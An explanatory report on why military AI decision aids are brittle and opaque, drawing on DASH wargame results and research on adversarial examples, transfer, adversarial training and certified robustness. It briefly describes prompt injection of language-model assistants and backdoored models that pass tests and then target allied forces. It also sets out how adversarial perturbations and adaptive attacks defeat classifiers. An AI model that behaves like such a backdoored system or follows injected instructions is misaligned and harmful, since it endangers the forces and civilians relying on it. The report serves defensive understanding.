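# AI Decision Aids in Contested Airspace: Why They Are Brittle and Opaque, How Adversaries Exploit Them, and How to Design Them to Resist

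## What an AI decision aid does in contested airspace

An AI decision aid is software that identifies objects, ranks them by the danger they pose or recommends what to do about them. A person, or a system under a person's supervision, makes the decision. Air forces want these aids because aircraft, drones and missiles can arrive too fast and in too large a number for a crew to sort by hand. Airspace is contested when an opponent can attack, jam, spoof or deceive those who use it. Jamming drowns a sensor or radio link in noise, while spoofing imitates a genuine signal. Some of the data an aid receives in contested airspace therefore comes from opponents trying to make it give wrong answers.

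In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) count a system as a decision aid only when a human uses it to make a decision, which excludes physical control such as guiding a missile in its last seconds. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that the directive therefore does not cover software that only makes recommendations, although forces already use such software in operations.

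### One aircraft, six stages

Suppose a radar picks up an unannounced object 120 kilometres from an airfield, flying toward it at 250 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner. In the eight minutes before it arrives, the defenders and their systems have to sense and track the object, fuse the sensor data, identify the object, rank the threat it poses and recommend a response, and a human has to decide what to do.

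Sensors receive energy as radar echoes, radio emissions, heat or light, and turn it into detections. Each detection records a time, a position (or at least a direction) and a signal strength. A single detection does not identify its source, which may be a bird, weather or a transmitter that an opponent has set up to produce it.

Tracking software takes in the stream of detections and works out which of them belong to the same object. It then keeps a track, the running estimate of that object's position, motion and identity. The textbook method predicts where the object should be by now and corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

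new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

For a single quantity such as range, K lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the sensor is precise and the prediction is poor. Eight seconds after the first detection, the software predicts a range of 118.0 kilometres. If the radar measures 117.6 and K is 0.5, the track moves halfway, to 117.8. Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate, commonly by giving more weight to the sensors that engineers believe are accurate. If the software treats a forged measurement as precise, it shifts the track as much as a true one would. The output is the air picture, the set of all current tracks, which is shown to operators and passed to the decision aid.

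The identification software combines the track with other evidence of the object's identity, such as its reply to a coded radio challenge, filed flight plans, its own emissions and perhaps a camera image. It then labels the object friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, often with a score. A correct coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too. If the example aircraft does not answer and matches no flight plan, the software might put the chance that it is hostile at 0.6.

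Threat ranking takes the labelled tracks and a list of what the force must defend, and orders the tracks by the threat they pose. A simple version multiplies the chance that an object is hostile by the harm it could do. The example aircraft, with a 0.6 chance of being hostile and a harm of 10, scores 6 and ranks above a track with a chance of 0.9 and a harm of 5, which scores 4.5. An opponent who lowers the aircraft's chance to 0.3 halves its score to 3 and drops it to second place, even though the radar has measured its position and speed perfectly.

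The recommendation stage adds the available aircraft, weapons and rules of engagement, and produces options. The US Air Force's Transformational Model breaks command and control into 52 separate choices. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, it starts by sorting a situation into entities that may be friendly, enemy, neutral or unidentified. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three of the functions, which run in sequence. One tool recommends possible actions against a target, a second ranks the capabilities that could carry out each action, and a third adds the supporting assets needed while the action runs. For the example aircraft, the first might recommend a radio warning, an inspection by fighters or an engagement; the second would pick the fighters, and the third would add a tanker and a data link.

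At the last stage, a person considers the options on a screen, any reasons the software displays, and any evidence from other sources, then gives an order, requests more information, or decides to wait. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that aids "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The chain supports their claim because each stage processes the previous stage's output as fact, so a wrong label at identification produces options that are computed well but directed at the wrong object.

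### Four kinds of aid

Engineers write fixed rules, such as one that raises an object's rank if it flies below a certain height, above a certain speed and toward a defended site. Anyone with access can read the rule and see why it fired. An opponent who works out a threshold can fly just on the other side of it.

A learned classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a radar return or an image. Engineers show it many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match, so nobody writes the rule it follows. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for NATO commanders, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) conclude that performance therefore depends on how well the training data represent the place where the classifier is used.

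A learned policy is a rule that links each situation to an action. Software usually learns one by trial and error in a simulator, shifting toward the actions that scored well. Probasco and colleagues report that a team in NATO's science and technology organisation is studying this method for decision support, and they warn that simulated data help only as far as the simulation matches reality. It is easier to simulate the flight of a missile accurately than the behaviour of an enemy commander.

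Language-model assistants read and write text. Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP are commercial examples, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System incorporates a model from Anthropic. Because such an assistant can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans, it is hard to tell where its tested uses end. Probasco and colleagues worry about demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to drones. If the text an assistant reads contains a message from an opponent, the model may also follow that message as an instruction, an attack that researchers call prompt injection.

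### How an opponent gets in, and what for

A brittle aid is accurate under the conditions in which it was trained and tested, but its accuracy drops sharply when those conditions change slightly. This is usually caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Probasco and colleagues give the civilian example of models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The problem is worse for military aids because adversaries hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so training data are thinnest where mistakes would do the most harm.

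An opaque aid gives users and testers no reliable way to see why it produced an output. This makes brittleness more dangerous, because a wrong label looks much like a right one when its basis is hidden. An operator who could see the actual basis might catch the error.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the aid err by manipulating its training data or its inputs. The attacker searches for the kind of unfamiliar inputs that weather and new equipment produce by accident.

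These attacks can happen before or during use. Before use, an opponent can corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that behaves normally in tests and then targets allied forces, and they cite research in which such behaviour survived standard safety measures. Both methods require access to the data or the model somewhere along the supply chain. During use, an opponent only needs to put something in front of a sensor or into a message, as with spoofed sensor data, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list. It is very hard for a defender to deny this kind of access in contested airspace, because the defender has to observe the opponent's aircraft.

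Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker who has a copy, through theft, capture or the developer's use of a publicly available model, can work out in private which inputs make it fail. An attacker without a copy can only observe which flights the defender intercepts, which it ignores and how long it takes to respond. Observation is slower and gives the defender a chance to notice the probing. Keeping the model secret therefore makes attacks harder, but every response to a real flight still reveals a little about the model.

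Two of the four results an attacker may want are a missed threat, where a hostile aircraft is classified as neutral or given too low a priority, and a defender's attack on a friend or civilian. Reducing the risk of one raises the risk of the other, since demanding more evidence before calling an aircraft hostile protects airliners but lets more attackers through. An opponent can exploit whichever error the defender is more willing to risk.

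The third aim is waste. Air University's *Effects of AI Enhanced Decision Making on Air Force Doctrine* raises the prospect of an enemy AI that manoeuvres forces specifically to use up the other side's munitions, working hours and lives. The side using the aid may then lose the exchange even if the aid identifies every object correctly.

The fourth is lost trust, which may be the easiest to cause. A few conspicuous false alarms could persuade a crew to ignore the aid or switch it off, and they would then get no benefit from it even when it is accurate. This can happen without any enemy involvement. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. An attacker can also exploit too much trust through automation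 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public figures on these aids are the US Air Force's own, from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). These are two-week wargames in Las Vegas in which software teams build tools beside the battle managers who try them out.

DASH 2, an experiment held in July 2025, focused on "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system against an already identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. Operators worked through 45-minute simulations of a generic red-versus-blue air campaign, and the companies corrected their code between runs. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and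 produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Reports of the speed-up differ widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, a factor of 120. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the machine time as ten seconds, while Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports "about 400 times faster". The option counts also differ. Major General Claude spoke of ten against three, far less than a thirty-fold increase. The officers may have been counting different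 things, such as raw output in one case and options fit to show a commander in the other. It is clear enough that the software was faster and produced more options, but no single multiple deserves much weight.

Ohlund described the software's error rate as comparable to human error but gave neither rate. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and he said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. Major General Claude gave the example of a tool proposing a weapon with an infrared seeker when it was too cloudy for the seeker to work. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. The volume of output makes errors harder to catch, since an operator who tried to check 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for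 each. The tools ranked their output, so the useful number would be the share of valid options at the top of the list, but the published accounts do not include it.

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools had the harder task of generating whole courses of action, which are sequences of moves with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Seven teams, again six from industry and one from the military, worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (confident false outputs).

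Ohlund qualified this gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately pushed the operators outside their normal training, under time pressure, with unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The company with the 97 percent score had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the narrative text so that its software could process them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and human performance in general, and the accounts give no scores for the other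 tools. The simulation did not fully include weather, the factor behind the infrared error in DASH 2. Staff announced its effects manually, as airfield closures or delays.

In May 2026 the Air Force chained tools from different vendors together in a larger experiment called MASH. One captain said his team now finished five or six taskings in the time one had taken. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH in mid-2026 that added problems drawn from game theory and rules of engagement that changed during play, but it gives no error figures.

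None of these accounts mentions an opponent attacking the aids, for example with false tracks, corrupted briefing data or planted messages. The red side in DASH 2 was there to supply targets. The Air Force calls its simulation periods "vulnerabilities", but the reports describe no security test in them. DASH 2 also began after the target had been identified, so it left out the stages at which spoofing would enter. The 97 percent is a score on a briefing package that the organisers wrote to be true. The Air Force may have run classified trials that included attacks on the aids.

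## Why learned models fail on unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

In the DASH experiments, the tools worked on information the organisers had prepared. In service, an aid also has to classify objects seen from new angles, in new weather or after an opponent has altered them. A learned model can fail badly on such inputs because training rewards any pattern that separates the examples, even one unrelated to the object.

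### Learning whatever separates the examples

A classifier works with features, which are measurable patterns in its input, such as an edge, a texture or the brightness of an image. In the simplest kind, the software multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which decides the label. The weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a useful feature by one condition. If the two labels are +1 and −1, and each feature averages zero over the data, a feature f is useful when

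average of (label × f) > 0

Training tends to give weight to any feature that meets this condition, because the feature helps reduce errors. This happens even if a person wouldn't recognise the feature or it won't match the label elsewhere.

Suppose engineers have 500 photographs of a missile launcher, all taken over one desert test range, and 500 photographs of trucks on roads. The launcher's shape separates the two sets, but so does pale sand. A classifier that relies mostly on sand can score 100 percent, even on photographs held back for testing, because those come from the same two places. It will then miss a launcher on a road and mistake a truck parked on sand for a launcher. Sand is an incidental feature, meaning that it matches the label in the training data but isn't part of the object. Viewing angle, time of day and a sensor's characteristic noise can also be incidental features.

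The engineers need examples that break the coincidence, such as launchers on roads and trucks on sand, which more photographs from the same range would not provide. A military developer often cannot get them. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article on the defence news site Defense One, explains that forces may hold a lot of overhead satellite or drone imagery but very little of any other type. Few people can photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every side, as developers of self-driving cars can with pedestrians. Staged exercises fill part of the gap, but they tend to reuse the same vehicles and places. Simulated images can add angles and backgrounds cheaply, but they include only the variations the engineers thought of, and flaws in the simulation can become incidental features too.

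The resulting failures can be gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in the cold because it has no training data from below-freezing weather. It also describes slow forms of distribution shift, such as changing landscapes in satellite images and dirt building up on a sensor. Even an update to the sensor's software can change the data enough to affect accuracy. Accuracy may then decline for weeks without any single event that would alert the crew.

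### The 2021 Air Force test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson told Defense One that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 percent. An operator who trusted that figure would expect 10 errors in 100 labels and get about 75.

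The figures are one officer's rounded numbers. The Defense One article does not give the number of images, the possible labels or the exact score in the first condition. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show how much of the drop came from the angle alone. Later retellings make the test sound more like a field trial than it was. Air Force Times, for example, describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", a phrase that does not appear in the Defense One article.

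Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited in the article, also traces brittleness to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Narrow data can explain the program's low accuracy, but not why it remained 90 percent confident.

### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier's confidence is usually just its score on a different scale. For two labels, the standard conversion is

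confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50 percent confidence, 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 4 gives 98 percent. The score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between the two labels, not on how close it is to the training data. In a linear model, an input twice as far from the boundary gets twice the score, so confidence climbs toward 100 percent as inputs move away from the boundary, even in regions where the model had no training examples.

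In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network should have had low confidence in every digit, but it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 percent of the images, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 92.8 percent. Noise differs from the training data more than a new viewing angle does, and the network was small by current standards, but the underlying problem has lasted. In 2023 the National Academies still judged that models cannot robustly detect when data fall outside what they trained on.

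Some models, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem because they respond strongly only to inputs near the points they have learned. In the same experiment, a network of this kind made no such errors on noise. But it generalises poorly, because an object that has moved or turned may no longer be near any learned point. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried to build deeper models that respond in the same way, but those that resisted manipulation could not fit even their training data well. In air defence, such a model would raise fewer confident false alarms but fail to recognise many real aircraft.

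### How small changes add up

An adversarial input, one that an opponent has shaped to cause a chosen error, can differ so little from the original that a person does not notice. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a short calculation for a linear model with n inputs (the pixels of an image, for instance):

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here each x is an input, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose an opponent can change each input by at most e. Changing input i by dᵢ changes the score by wᵢdᵢ, and this product can be no larger than e × |wᵢ|. The opponent reaches that limit on every input at once by lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. The score then falls by

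e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight.

If a classifier has 1,000 inputs with an average weight of 0.02, and e is 0.1, the score can move by 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2. That could lower a score of 1 to −1, reducing the classifier's confidence that the object is hostile from 73 percent to 27 percent. With 10 inputs, the same change per input would move the score by only 0.02.

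Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. If every weight has size 0.02 and each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.06, and the confidence stays between roughly 72 and 74 percent. A model can therefore pass a test with noisy sensor data and still be easy to manipulate. An opponent who can influence only 100 of the 1,000 inputs, perhaps by altering part of a real object, moves the score by 0.2 and lowers the confidence only to 69 percent. To lower it further, the opponent has to make larger and more visible changes.

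Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A linear model that told threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6 percent on ordinary images and 99 percent on manipulated ones, although people could still read the digits easily. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so the method replaces the weights with the slope of the network's error at a given image. Changing each image by one step along that slope made a deep network misread 89.4 percent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Networks trained on images with random noise still misread 86 to 90 percent of the manipulated digits.

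### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a single step as a sign that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, a property engineers build in to make training easier. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear explanation with a method for locating every kink on a straight line between two inputs. The line between an image and its manipulated version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas a strictly linear account would place both images on the same piece. The slope at the original image was also a poor estimate of the slopes along the line, with an average error above 250 percent. Networks trained to resist manipulation had fewer kinks, the opposite of what one would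 expect if too much linearity were the cause.

These results are strong evidence against the strict version of the account. A looser version could still be right, because many small changes may add up even when the slope varies, and the one-step attack did work.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. When they sampled its advice at regular intervals, it looked mostly symmetric and sensible. With their exact method, they found a band of distances at which the advice jumped from a weak left turn to a strong one, and an area behind the aircraft where the network could advise turning toward an intruder on the left. These errors lay between the points an ordinary test would have checked, and they occurred without anyone manipulating the inputs.

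Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data instead. They argue that ordinary images contain features that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People cannot see these fragile features, but a classifier trained for accuracy uses them. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested that classifier on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

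The new classifier must have learned something from the alterations that also holds in real photographs. It scored 63.3 percent when the wrong labels were random and 43.7 percent when every class had one fixed wrong label, compared with 95.3 percent for ordinary training. If the alterations were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. A little visible information may have leaked into the random version, but that cannot explain the second result, because everything visible in those images pointed to the wrong answer and would have lowered the score.

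Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature can help one kind of training without being informative in general. They tested the fragile features with three other training methods that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Across all four methods, the robust features from CIFAR-10 kept at least 79 percent of the usefulness of the full images, while the fragile ones fell as low as 31 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to a training method, which weakens the claim that they are real properties of the objects. The objection matters less for a target-recognition aid that learns from labelled images, because the shortcuts work in that setting.

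More recent work looks at how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, meaning separate numbers in which to hold them, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, separates 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The features must therefore overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others:

reading of feature j = its own strength + sum of (strength of each other feature × its overlap with j)

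On ordinary images few features are active, so the extra sum is small. An opponent can slightly activate many features that overlap with "hostile". If 50 such features each overlap by 0.1 and each rises by 0.2, the "hostile" reading rises by 1. Small effects add up as they do in the linear account, but inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training, which uses manipulated inputs with correct labels, reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,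 used the overlaps between features in small artificial networks to calculate the most damaging change to an input. An attack program found nearly identical changes, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

Superposition and fragile features may be part of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen the fragile features in advance, the network dropped exactly those. Gorton and Lewis say that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism, and the direct evidence for superposition still comes mostly from small networks. The explanation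 matters in practice because, if fragile features in the data are the main cause, collecting more of the same data will not remove the weakness.

### Why one attack works on several models

An adversarial input made for one model often fools others, even those with different designs or training data. Because of this effect, which researchers call transfer, an opponent who cannot obtain the defender's model may still learn something useful for attacking it from another model that does a similar job, so keeping the model secret offers less protection than it appears to.

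Each explanation attributes transfer to something the models share. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. They tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial digits made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared fragile features. They trained five network designs on their mislabelled images, and the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original model. Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer between their artificial networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

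Military developers may make their networks more alike by starting from the same public models. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how a developer could adapt a vehicle recogniser built for self-driving cars to recognise military aircraft. This changes only a small part of the network, so they argue that weaknesses in the original are likely to remain, and an opponent can download the original to study it. They did not test this on a weapon system. Their argument is consistent with the finding in the National Academies' *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Software Systems* (2025) that adversarial inputs often work equally well on several networks trained on different data.

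Having several models vote adds little protection if the models are alike. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in the random elements of their training, such as their starting points. The group still misclassified 87.9 percent of adversarial digits made to fool just one of the twelve. Models that learned in different ways may offer more protection, since Li and colleagues found that attacks hardly transferred between training methods. Feldman and colleagues recommend developing diverse models in secure settings, which costs more because each model needs its own data, training and testing.

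### Larger and more broadly trained models

A model trained on a wider range of images should cope better with distribution shift if the added images cover the conditions in which it will be used. If the training images show both launchers and trucks from overhead and from the side, viewing angle no longer distinguishes them, so the model is less likely to rely on it. General image collections are unlikely to include such varied views of an opponent's rarest equipment.

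Research on superposition from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a network's vulnerability depends partly on how many features it packs into each dimension. A network with twice the dimensions that learns four times as many features would pack twice as many into each dimension, so a larger and more broadly trained model could be better on unfamiliar scenes but no harder to manipulate. This is inferred from the theory and has not been measured. Gorton and Lewis worked with toy networks and ResNet18, and Stevinson and colleagues worked with artificial networks and 12-layer image models trained on small pictures, so their experiments do not show whether the largest current vision models are less brittle.

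## Hardening a model and making it report doubt

Engineers can limit these failures by changing how a model learns or how it answers. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing make a model's label harder for an adversary to change. Other methods don't change the label but are meant to show when it is unreliable.

### Training on manipulated examples

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the objective of adversarial training in its standard form:

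minimise over weights w: average over the data of [ maximum over allowed d of loss(w, x + d, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, d is a change to the input, and the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The maximum represents an opponent choosing the most damaging d, and the minimum represents engineers choosing weights that keep the resulting loss as small as possible.

In practice, the training software moves an image in small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range. It then adjusts the weights using the altered image. With a ten-step search, each adjustment takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The search can miss the change that raises the loss most, so the method doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every change, even within the allowed range.

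RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same group of attacks on every model it lists. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 and lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. An ordinary model gets 94.78 percent of the unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones. The 2017 paper's model scores 87.14 percent on unaltered images and 44.04 percent on attacked ones. In April 2026 the leading model, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, scored 93.68 and 73.71 percent, so it still misread more than a quarter of the attacked images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

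The one-point loss of ordinary accuracy in those figures comes from an uneven comparison, because the leading model is also a larger network with far more training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the size of the allowed changes. About half the comparisons use only a similar design, and with exact matches alone, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the loss was 8.5 points. An aid with that loss would mislabel 85 more objects in every 1,000, even without an attack.

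The loss was smaller in a radar experiment. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ground vehicles. They trained one network normally, one against small pixel changes, and one against simulated reflectors, which add a few strong echoes to the image as real metal structures would. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent.

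| Test images | Normal training | Trained against pixel changes | Trained against reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| Small pixel changes | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |

Training against pixel changes gave almost no protection from reflectors, and training against reflectors made the network worse on pixel changes, so developers have to guess which attack to expect. For an aid in contested airspace, the reflector column probably matters more, because an opponent can usually alter the object but not the image file. However, the reflectors were only simulated, and even the network trained against them got fewer than half the images right when there were three reflectors. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, similarly argues that a single measure of pixel changes hides a model's worst failures,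 so it uses three.

Adversarial training also tends to need wider or deeper networks, which is a problem on a small satellite or drone. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of radar-recognition networks that contributed least to robustness relative to the computing they used. The pruned networks were up to 18.3 times smaller, and their robustness stayed within a tolerance set in advance. Longer training does not replace good design, because it can make a network less robust. In an experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), accuracy on attacked test images peaked partway through training and then fell, so engineers need a separate set of attacked images to decide when to stop.

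### Defences that fail against a tailored attack

A robustness score is an upper limit on a model's robustness, because it reflects only the attacks tried so far. RobustBench lists several models whose scores fell when researchers adapted the attack to the defence. One fell from 75.28 to 73.10 percent, another from 71.28 to 64.20 percent, and a third from 18.50 to 7.40 percent.

Defences often fail this way because they make a damaging input harder to find but don't remove it. Many attacks follow the slope of the model's error. If a defence rounds the numbers inside the network, tiny changes have no effect, so the slope becomes zero and the attack stops, although a slightly larger change would still flip the label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the slope. This technique caused the drop to 73.10 percent. The drop to 64.20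 percent came from adding attacks made for an earlier adversarially trained model, on which the developers had built their defence. The third model's score fell partly because of an attack that ignores slopes and tries many random changes.

RobustBench's organisers call adaptive evaluations, which tailor attacks to each defence, valuable but too slow to standardise, so they restrict the kinds of model they accept. If a developer runs only a standard set of attacks on an unusual defence, a good result may therefore show only that the attacks were poorly suited to it. Adversarial training has a better record, as the leaderboard lists no later attack that lowers the 2017 adversarially trained model's score of 44.04 percent.

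### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the contest between attacks and defences with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy and return the most common label. They train the underlying model on noisy images so that it can still recognise them. If the top label wins a share p of the votes, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result:

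R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. When the noise is strong, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the top label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.32 could lower it from 90 to 74 percent, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent, where the label may flip.

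The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 brightness steps to one value, or 16 steps to each of 100 values. If an opponent alters every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the radius covers less than half a step per value. The RobustBench test on ImageNet allows changes of up to four steps per value.

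Physical changes are usually much larger. Turning the aircraft, repainting it or viewing it through fog alters most of the image. In Peng and colleagues' radar images, a single simulated reflector produced an average change of 2.87, more than four times the example radius. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius that large would require the model to give the same label to all but about five in a billion noisy copies. Doubling the noise lowers this requirement to 99.8 percent of copies but also hides the target. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' model labelled 67 percent of ordinary images correctly at σ = 0.25 but only 44 percent at σ = 1. At σ = 1, it gave a correct label with a certified radius of 3 for only 12 percent of images.

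*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that other forms of noise can certify regions of other shapes. Engineers would still have to translate "a reflector on the roof" into a region of pixel values. The certificate also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so a launcher that the model mistakes for a truck can receive a large certified radius as a truck.

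The proof is also slow, because software can't calculate p exactly and has to estimate a cautious lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for one ImageNet picture on a 2018 graphics card. A plain vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but even if all 100 agree, they support a radius of only 0.75 at σ = 0.5 with the same statistical confidence. An aid could use the plain vote on live tracks and leave the full calculation to testing before deployment.

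### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Neither method helps when the correct label is missing from the model's list. A classifier trained without examples of a new drone will label it as something else. A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input and flags it if the score passes a cut-off.

The model's own confidence is the simplest score, but it can be high even on random noise. Another score, called energy, uses the numbers from which the model calculates its confidence:

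energy = −log( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

Each s is the model's score for one label. Suppose one input gets scores of 8 and 4 and another gets 4 and 0. Confidence is 98 percent for both because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Their energies are −8.02 and −4.02, and the second input's higher energy shows that the model responded to it more weakly. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, cites research on ordinary photographs in which unknown objects had higher energy. It criticizes the method based on this finding for needing labelled examples of the unknown classes. Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples.

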